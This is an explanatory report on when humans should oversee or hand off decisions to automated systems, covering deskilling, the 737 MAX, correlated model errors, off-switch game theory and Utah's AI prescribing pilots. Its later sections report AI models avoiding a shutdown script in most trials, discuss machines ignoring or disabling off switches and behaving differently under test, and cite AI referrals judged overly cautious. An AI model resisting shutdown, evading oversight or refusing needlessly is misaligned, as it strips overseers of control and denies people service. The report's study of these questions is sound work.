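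error rate now = normal rate + (1 − checking effort) × remaining effect of past errors

Suppose an agent normally makes one error every ten hours, but each error raises that rate by 0.4 errors an hour, and the increase halves every hour. Just after two errors in quick succession, the rate is 0.9 errors an hour, nine times normal. If four hours then pass without another error, the rate drops to 0.15. Human checking reduces the increase caused by past errors but not the normal rate.

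The model's other inputs are the quality of the project so far, the cost of human work and checking, the cost of each handover, and how much the supervisor dislikes unpredictable results. Yan and colleagues used a learning program to find a good policy by trial and error in simulation. Under this policy, recent errors make a human takeover more likely, but no fixed number of errors triggers one. After a period of human control with few or no errors, the policy calls for less checking and is more likely to return control to the machine.

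In the simulations, this policy scored −93.6 when the agent started in control, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. The scores combine benefits and costs in arbitrary units, and higher is better. When the human started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in control. Without information about the timing of past errors, the learned policy scored −97.2 when the human started in control, worse than never handing over control.

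The best division of work depended heavily on the assumed effect of past errors. When the agent started in control, the human's share of the time was 0.9% at half the standard effect, 46.4% at the standard effect and 73.6% at one and a half times it. Records of real coding agents showed that past errors help predict later ones, but the test covered only 52 errors in 78 sessions. A second set of agent runs gave a similar result.

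The model assumes the supervisor learns of errors promptly and is just as capable after a long quiet spell. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt both assumptions. If the supervisor's skill and attention fade while the agent works alone, a late takeover achieves less than the model predicts, so the supervisor may be justified in stepping in earlier or more regularly.

### How reliance can justify itself

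Deskilling also lowers the automation threshold. In the earlier example from Amin and colleagues, the information overlap was 0.45 and the threshold was 1.55. If the machine and the human both have a precision of 1, the human should stay, because the pair's expected squared error is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the machine alone.

Suppose the human relies on the machine for a few years and the precision of their own evidence falls by half. The threshold drops to 0.72. The machine has not improved, but it now does better alone than the pair does, because the pair's error has risen to 0.54. An organisation that made the comparison only at this point would remove the human. That would be the right choice between the two remaining options, but the organisation's error would still be 15% higher than when it started.

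The Polish figures may show doctors' skills weakening in this way. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI seemed to help. But both rates were below the 28.4% from before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already lost skill. A fair test would compare the machine with people who still regularly work without one.

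Maintaining the skill isn't always worth the cost, even when there is a vicious circle of this kind. Gan and Gan model an organisation that chooses how much to spend on keeping its people able to check work without an automated checker. With a weaker checker, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With a much better one, the organisation caught 99.3% while the checker worked, but it stopped routine practice and caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. Letting the skill go was cheaper in their model, even though the organisation foresaw the loss. Keeping detection at 50% or more during any failure would have raised its costs by about 15%.

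Whether practice is worth its cost depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a missed error does. Suppose a team handles 10,000 cases a year, 5% of them contain an error, and the checker is down 1% of the time. The team then handles 100 cases without the checker, five of which contain errors. Raising detection from 21.5% to 50% would catch about 1.4 more errors a year. If the practice costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself only if each missed error costs more than about $35,000, so it is easy to justify for a reactor but hard to justify for expense claims. This estimate leaves out errors that practised staff would catch while the checker was working.

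If work can safely stop when the machine fails, the organisation may not need the skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. The worst arrangement is to rely on people to take over without giving them the practice they need.

### Keeping supervisors capable

Scheduled manual practice is the most direct remedy for deskilling. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. American rules require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Gan and Gan also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. This fits the case for regular practice, but the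 pilots who had done more recent flying may have differed in other ways.

People have to practice before a failure happens. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, so a team has to start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs.

Practice without the machine can also harm the people the work is meant to help. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If that difference is due to the AI, every 100 examinations they do without it for practice could leave about eight patients with a missed polyp. Experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their practice would do patients little or no harm. Simulators avoid this problem, but Bainbridge pointed out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought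 of.

Planted test errors can show whether a supervisor is still paying attention. Anthropic's experiment did this safely by changing only the text that testers saw. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses planted errors should take a break, change tasks or retrain. But a single miss is weak evidence. Even with 25 planted errors, the estimate of one person's catch rate could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points, so the results are more useful for assessing a whole team. Anthropic's testers didn't know about the planted commands, so the experiment doesn't show whether people look harder when they expect them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling people afterwards which errors were planted might reduce that problem.

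Deciding before seeing the machine's answer counters automation bias, since the person has no answer to accept yet. It also keeps the person in practice and produces the paired records an organisation needs to decide which cases a human should handle. But the person has to do the whole job, so the machine saves no time. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. The method is impractical for someone supervising a coding agent, who would have to write the program first. Where it is practical, an organisation could limit the extra work by using it for a random 5% of cases.

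## What a human veto protects against

A supervisor who misses most of a machine's errors may still be worth having if the few they catch would have been disasters. This is the main safety objection to letting machines decide alone. Accuracy comparisons use averages, which are a poor measure of failures that are rare, that happen everywhere at once, or that come from a machine pursuing a goal nobody wanted.

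Suppose a human operator makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, and each mistake does 10 units of harm. A machine makes only one in every 10,000. Most of its mistakes also do 10 units of harm, but 1% are catastrophes that do 100,000 units each. Over a million decisions, the human makes about 1,000 mistakes and does 10,000 units of harm. The machine makes about 100 mistakes, but one is a catastrophe, so it does about 101,000 units of harm, roughly ten times as much as the human. A trial of 100,000 decisions probably wouldn't reveal this, because it would have about a 90% chance of including no catastrophe.

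### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when it was already high relative to the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

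The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false high reading:

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before 610 | About 20° higher | Disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor | Landed |
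| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 nose-down commands, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° higher | Apparently disconnected the motor, then reconnected it | 157 people died |

Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset the system, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The pilots of Lion Air 610 went through this cycle for about six minutes. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight ended it by using two other switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The problem returned when they tried turning the power back on, so they moved the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

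Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and correct it immediately. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the final Indonesian report, puts the assumed response time at three seconds and adds that the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. On the real flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and it set off alerts that the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The pilots therefore had to choose between several procedures while the nose kept dropping.

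The pilots may also never have heard of MCAS, the system they were trying to diagnose. A summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, describes MCAS as "undisclosed".

Boeing classified unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond promptly. A lower classification means less demanding safety requirements for the design. Boeing's safety case therefore depended heavily on how likely pilots were to make a mistake. The NTSB points out that a joint FAA and industry study found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating this likelihood for a particular design.

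After the first crash, the FAA also relied on the pilots. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell crews to cut power to the stabilizer's motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor apparently had power again, and a few seconds later MCAS commanded the nose down again.

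The changes that returned the aircraft to service, as the FAA (2020) describes them, were mainly to the machine:

- MCAS compares both sensors before it activates.
- It activates only once each time the sensors show a high angle.
- It can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilot loses control of the aircraft's pitch.
- A separate monitor detects and shuts down faulty commands to the stabilizer.

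Boeing also revised the emergency procedures and pilot training, and added a standard alert that warns pilots when sensors disagree. The FAA said it wanted safety after a stabilizer failure to no longer depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. Pilots can still override MCAS at any time, according to Boeing's *737 Updates*.

These accidents support the objection to relying on average accuracy. MCAS did roughly what its designers intended, given the reading it received, and any number of flights with good sensors would have made it look safe. But they are weaker evidence for the human veto. All three crews had the power to cut off MCAS, and only one of them saved the aircraft. (Three flights are far too few to estimate how often other crews would have succeeded.)

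### The same mistake everywhere

Imagine 1,000 doctors who each read 100 scans and get 1% of them wrong, at random and independently of each other. A hospital network then replaces them with one program that also gets 1% wrong, but always the same kind of scan, such as those showing one rare tumour. The expected number of errors is the same, but other things change:

| | 1,000 independent doctors | One program |
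|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 100,000 scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a second opinion repeats an error | 1% | 100% |
| Expected errors if the rare kind becomes 20% of scans | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The second row assumes that the patient gets a second opinion from another of the doctors or from another hospital using the same program. Doctors' errors are easier to detect because their colleagues usually disagree with them, whereas the program gives the same wrong answer everywhere, so comparing hospitals does not expose its errors. In the worst case, shown in the third row, a new scanner or a new strain of a disease can make a rare kind of case common, and the program's error rate rises in every hospital on the same day.

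The program is easier to correct than 1,000 doctors, because once someone finds a shared error, engineers can fix it everywhere at once, while nobody can retrain that many doctors overnight. But finding the error is difficult, because it takes a source of information that doesn't share it.

Each hospital may still be right to choose the program. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to every organisation that adopts it but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures coincide.

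Using programs from different companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

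Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. This would make one model a weaker check on another just as people come to rely on such checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind across 568 questions.

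How surprising this similarity is depends on how much one expects independent models to agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so their data couldn't distinguish a hard question from a blind spot that all the models share.

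For safety, why models fail on the same cases matters less than whether people fail on them too. When a scan is hard for every model but easy for a radiologist, a radiologist is a more useful check than a second model, which would not help. Neither helps when the scan is hard for radiologists as well.

People share errors too, so the table makes the doctors look better than they are. Because real doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, their mistakes are not random. The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island came partly from their training, so checks by other operators with the same training would not have been fully independent.

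### Expertise and the right goal

Bad sensors and shared blind spots make a machine worse at its task, but a machine can also be dangerous because it is very good at the wrong task. An accuracy test can't detect this, because it only compares the machine's answers with the ones someone has already decided are right. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, would have scored perfectly on output in the months before its owner went bankrupt. Tests of behaviour may also miss a wrong goal if a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

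A machine with the wrong goal is more dangerous when it is more skilled, because it pursues that goal more effectively. This weakens the argument that the better decision-maker should have the final say. A surgeon knows far more than a patient about an operation, but the patient still decides whether to have it, because the patient's life and preferences are at stake. A human veto over a machine can be justified for the same reason, even if the human is worse at every technical part of the job.

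The argument for a human veto is weaker when the goal is clear. In chess the rules define the goal, so a weaker player has no grounds to overrule the engine. The goal of emergency braking is nearly as clear. It is much less clear how an AI agent running a business should weigh profit against honesty.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. A robot in the model can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain whether the action would help.

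If the human always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting on its own, because the human allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. This is true even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

People make mistakes, though. In a simplified version of the game, the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Call the expected benefit B (the gain multiplied by its probability) and the expected harm D (the loss multiplied by its probability). Acting at once is worth B − D on average. Asking is worth (1 − ε) × B − ε × D, because the human sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Asking is better when

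ε < D / (B + D)

(This assumes that B is larger than D. Otherwise the robot's best alternative to asking is to switch itself off.)

The table works this out for an action that either gains 10 or loses 40.

| Robot's estimate of the chance of a loss | B | D | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who errs 10% of the time | Highest ε at which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
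| 10% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.7 | 31% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 3.9% |

The human is equally reliable in both rows, but the robot should ask only in the first. In the second, it is so confident that the human's mistakes seem likely to do more harm than its own. The formula is the earlier break-even rule for human review with the size of the harms included, but here the machine applies it.

A robot that decides when to ask a human has a serious weakness, because it relies on its own estimate of the harm. If the true chance of a loss is 10% but the robot puts it at 1%, it will stop asking when asking would still be very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". In their model, a robot that is certain of its goal defers only to a human who never errs.

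The paper's own version treats human error more realistically. It assumes people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, so they are more likely to stop a large harm than a small one. This makes the case for asking the human stronger than it is with a fixed ε. However, the paper also gives an example in which the machine should clearly not ask: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

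Making a robot as unsure as possible about its goal doesn't solve the problem, because the robot then can't tell good actions from bad ones well enough to be useful. Its performance suffers more as the number of possible actions grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human is the only source of information about the goal in their game. If the robot could learn about the goal another way, it might disable the off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

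Even a slightly unreliable connection can remove the incentive to ask. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The robot treats every value to her from −10 to 90 as equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the robot always receives her answer correctly. By the formula above, asking is worth less than booking outright if the robot mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. Neth adds that a machine designed to be especially risk-averse may not value new information at all, because evidence can mislead.

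### Whether a machine should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses the orders it receives to learn what the human wants. The paper proves that if the human sometimes gives bad orders, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys. The benefit comes entirely from disobeying, since a robot that always obeys can never do better than the human's orders.

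This result assumes that the robot's model includes the right features, meaning the things people can care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models with missing features, as if a robot that plans journeys accounted for speed and cost but not safety. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest including too many features rather than too few.

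They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

A machine with exactly the right goal may still have a good reason to act without human approval. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the machine can detect which version the deletion code is for. The machine can request approval to run the code but can't tell the person which version it is for. Modern code crashes the computer if the versions don't match, while mismatched legacy code does little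 harm. If the machine always requests approval, the best possible average payoff is 1. If it requests approval only for modern code and runs legacy code right away, the average rises to 1.75.

Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. This is the argument from expertise, and it depends on both sides wanting the same thing. If their goals differ, the better-informed side may use what it knows against the other.

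Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a programming error that gives the machine the wrong goal. (CIRL is the theory of value-learning machines behind the off-switch game.) There is a 10% chance of a sign error that makes the machine count a large loss as a large gain. The error matters half the time, so in 5% of cases the machine takes an action that makes the human lose 50 units, an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 units, so on average the machine does more harm than good.

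An off switch doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it. The faulty machine expects a gain from the harmful action whatever it learns from the human's order, so it ignores the order. But if programmers hard-code the machine to stop on command, the human can let it act when it works properly, which gains 1, and stop it when it doesn't. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average.

Hard-coding isn't a complete solution either. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty machine avoids the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates new problems, because a large enough reward makes even a sound machine shut down. Carey's main point still seems right. A stop command that relies on one small, carefully checked piece of code is safer than one that relies on the machine's entire model of human values, since that model may be what has gone wrong.

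*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether people have a single consistent set of preferences for a machine to learn. If values such as freedom and safety can't be measured on one scale, a machine that is uncertain about the right trade-off between them may have no right answer to find.

### Do machines resist being stopped?

These models show what a machine would have a reason to do, not how often real systems do it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this result leaves out the effect of a request to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something is badly wrong, so it would give a machine that puts some weight on human preferences a new reason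 to comply. Expecting the machine to cause a catastrophe anyway requires assuming that it is deeply confused about those preferences or gives them very little weight.

Thorstad also reviews a 2026 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued 88–95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 2% after an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply.

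The models may therefore have been trying to finish their assigned task rather than protect themselves. The task was harmless, and newer models have replaced these, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a capable agent with much to lose from stopping would behave. Even so, a 2% failure rate would be high for an emergency stop.

Training a machine not to resist shutdown can also make it less useful. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between short and long runs, which removes a reason to avoid shutdown. In a simple coin-collecting game, such an agent chooses the longer run only about half the time, even when it could collect many more coins that way.

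### Sensors, limits and stop buttons

A human veto can cause an accident, as it did at Three Mile Island. People also overrule good decisions in ordinary work, as most judges who were given a bail algorithm did. To be worthwhile, a veto has to prevent more harm than it causes, and protect people better than spending the same money on engineering would.

A second sensor often protects against bad inputs better than a person does. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in 10,000, and crews correct nine out of ten of these failures. That leaves one accident in 100,000 flights. If the software instead compares two sensors and does nothing when they disagree, an accident requires both to fail together. This would happen on one flight in 100 million if their failures were independent, but they rarely are. For example, ice blocked several speed probes at once on Air France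 447. Even if 1% of failures affect both sensors, though, there would be one accident in a million flights, a tenth of the rate when relying on the crew.

Limits on what the machine can do protect against a wider range of failures than a human veto does, because they work whatever the cause. The redesigned MCAS can't move the stabilizer so far that the pilot can't counteract it, whether the fault is in a sensor, in the software or in something nobody has thought of. Similarly, a spending limit caps how much an AI agent can spend on purchases, whatever goes wrong. However, these limits also restrict the machine when it is right.

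Extra sensors don't help when a machine correctly follows a wrong specification. A limit can contain the damage, but someone still has to notice that the result is not what people wanted. A person can sometimes do this without understanding how the machine reached its decision. For example, a factory owner could see unsold bottles piling up.

A person with a veto is useful only if they rarely intervene without cause. The machine in the first example causes one catastrophe per million decisions, an average harm of 0.1 units per decision. Stopping half of these catastrophes prevents 0.05 units of harm per decision. If each false override does 10 units of harm, the person does more harm than they prevent once they wrongly override more than one decision in 200. The reviewer in the earlier example, who overturned 3% of correct decisions, would be at six times that limit.

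## How much evidence is needed before review is dropped

Before removing a human check, an organisation needs to know how often the machine would do serious harm without it. Rarer harms take more cases to measure, so a short record with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine handles n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is approximately

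p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule gives an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A machine that made no errors in 250 cases may be nearly perfect, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

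The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, as in the earlier examples, 250 cases with no detected errors are compatible with an error rate of 3%. The cases must also be independent and similar to those the machine will handle later, so ten renewals for one patient provide less evidence than one renewal for each of ten patients.

Whether 1.2% is good enough depends on how often people fail at the same job. If they fail in 2% of cases, 250 clean cases already favour the machine, but if they fail in 0.1%, the machine would need about 3,000.

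### Aviation's billion hours

Certification rules for large airliners require that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable". Regulators take this to mean about one such failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

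Engineers therefore rely on analysing the design. They list the ways each part can fail, work out which combinations would be catastrophic, and calculate how likely those are. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion hours. Testing can support the figure for a single computer, because running 100 of them for 3,000 hours each (about four months) without a failure provides the 300,000 failure-free hours needed.

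Testing can't easily show that the two computers fail independently. As with the paired sensors discussed earlier, even a few shared failures greatly increase the risk. If 1% of failures affect both computers, the aircraft is lost at 100 times the target rate. The analysis also depends on other assumptions being right, such as Boeing's about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond.

Software is harder still, since two copies of the same program contain the same bugs. Certification mainly addresses this by checking how engineers specified, wrote and tested the program. That works poorly for a language model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows, so nobody can check them one by one. Engineers can still analyse the ordinary software around the model. For example, a fixed list of permitted drugs that excludes opioids stops a prescribing program from supplying them, whatever the model outputs.

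### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is running a public experiment in removing human review in stages, each conditional on the results of the one before. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI system under supervision. In January 2026, the office launched a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions.

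Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national record of the prescriptions they have filled and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, from blood pressure tablets to antidepressants. According to a later memo from the office (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before the launch, the office also accepted advice from doctors and pharmacists to remove several riskier drugs.

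Two other pilots follow the same pattern. Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions, but only for acne. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes those of Legion's.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
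|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

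Nolla also needs the state's written approval and a record free of serious adverse events before each step. Two doctors independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients.

The stages limit how much harm an undetected fault can do. If Doctronic's first 250 patients produce no dangerous renewals, the rate could still be 1.2%, or about 12 among the next 1,000 patients. Doctors would review those renewals soon after the system issued them, in time to correct many. In the last stage, most renewals get no review at all. If the system then made ten dangerous mistakes in a month of 10,000 renewals, a random 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing all ten, and a 5% sample would have a 60% chance. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that designs like this make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Patients and pharmacists can still ask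 for a doctor at every stage, but they have to suspect a problem first.

A poor system can also pass a test on a small sample. If doctors would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions, the system has about a one in eight chance of scoring over 98% on its first 250 decisions, but almost no chance of then scoring over 99% on the next 1,000. Legion's second stage is therefore much stricter, although it takes place after the drugs have gone out.

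The agreement requires only 250 patients in all for Doctronic's first stage, an average of 1.3 per drug, so a perfect score would provide almost no evidence about most of the drugs on the list. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Across the list's nine classes, that would be 2,250 reviews and a considerably better test, but the agreement doesn't require that many.

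Like the aviation engineers, experts in Utah reasoned about what could go wrong without waiting for it to happen, and they found a problem that so small a sample would probably have missed. In May 2026, after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners see a doctor at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.

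### The dispute over Doctronic

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state could also change or cancel the pilot at any time, and it invited the board to review the data.

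This is a good answer about the first stage, but it doesn't settle the board's main concern, which applies most strongly to the last stage, when most patients will get a renewal that no doctor has seen. The state's position depends on a clear standard for moving to the next stage. Doctronic's agreement names the measures, such as how often the system and doctors agree, but sets no required figure. Choosing a pass mark before seeing the results is safer, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the system scored is enough.

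In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

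The first doctor accepted 91% of the renewals, and a second doctor reviewed only the rest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This procedure could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. If both doctors had been required to approve each renewal, the score could not have been above 91%.

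Neither figure would meet Legion's pass mark of 98%, and only the higher one would meet Nolla's 95%. This doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, because the pilots involve different drugs and the companies may count disagreements differently. But it does show how much depends on the pass mark, which Doctronic's agreement leaves open. The true rate behind the remaining 3% could be as high as nearly 8% if the sample was 100 recommendations, or about 4% if it was 1,000.

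Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage seven months after it began. It also reported that doctors would check 10% of cases in the next stage, but the agreement requires them to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals. Finding no failures in 1,000 cases would put the failure rate below 0.3%, while finding none in 100 would only put it below 3%.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new ones could end with AI providing care plans and medication without human review.

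### What agreement with doctors proves

Doctronic's score measures how often doctors employed or contracted by the company agreed with its system. These doctors have an obvious interest in the pilot's success, and the state has begun an independent review. A more basic limitation is that reviewers judge each renewal from the information the AI has gathered, and using independent doctors wouldn't change that.

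Suppose a patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription, but the patient doesn't know and the record of filled prescriptions doesn't show it. The system approves the renewal, a doctor reads the same summary and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The doctor and the system have almost complete information overlap, as defined in the earlier model, so the doctor's agreement adds little evidence that the decision was right. According to the state's own memo, a full medical record may include kidney function, blood pressure trends, allergies and hospital notes that the record of filled prescriptions lacks. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection from the pharmacy side, that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a drug that lowers it, while Doctronic's system can't.

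The state replies that human prescribers often have no better information. Busy doctors approve queues of renewals with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. This is a fair point, since the alternative to the AI is an ordinary renewal, not an ideal one. But the memo concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended encouraging patients, but not requiring them, to share their records or speak to a doctor.

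Agreement rates can also mislead because the system may be right when it disagrees with a doctor. And if many ordinary renewals are careless, a system that perfectly imitates doctors will be careless as well. The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and wants evaluations to look for missed clinical problems, medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, and worse results for disadvantaged groups.

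A direct test would be to randomly assign patients to AI renewal or ordinary renewal, then compare hospital admissions, harmful drug reactions and gaps in treatment. This would take far more patients than Utah's stages include. If ordinary renewals lead to serious harm in one patient in 1,000 and the AI doubles that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that measured something that changes more often, such as blood pressure or missed doses, would need fewer.

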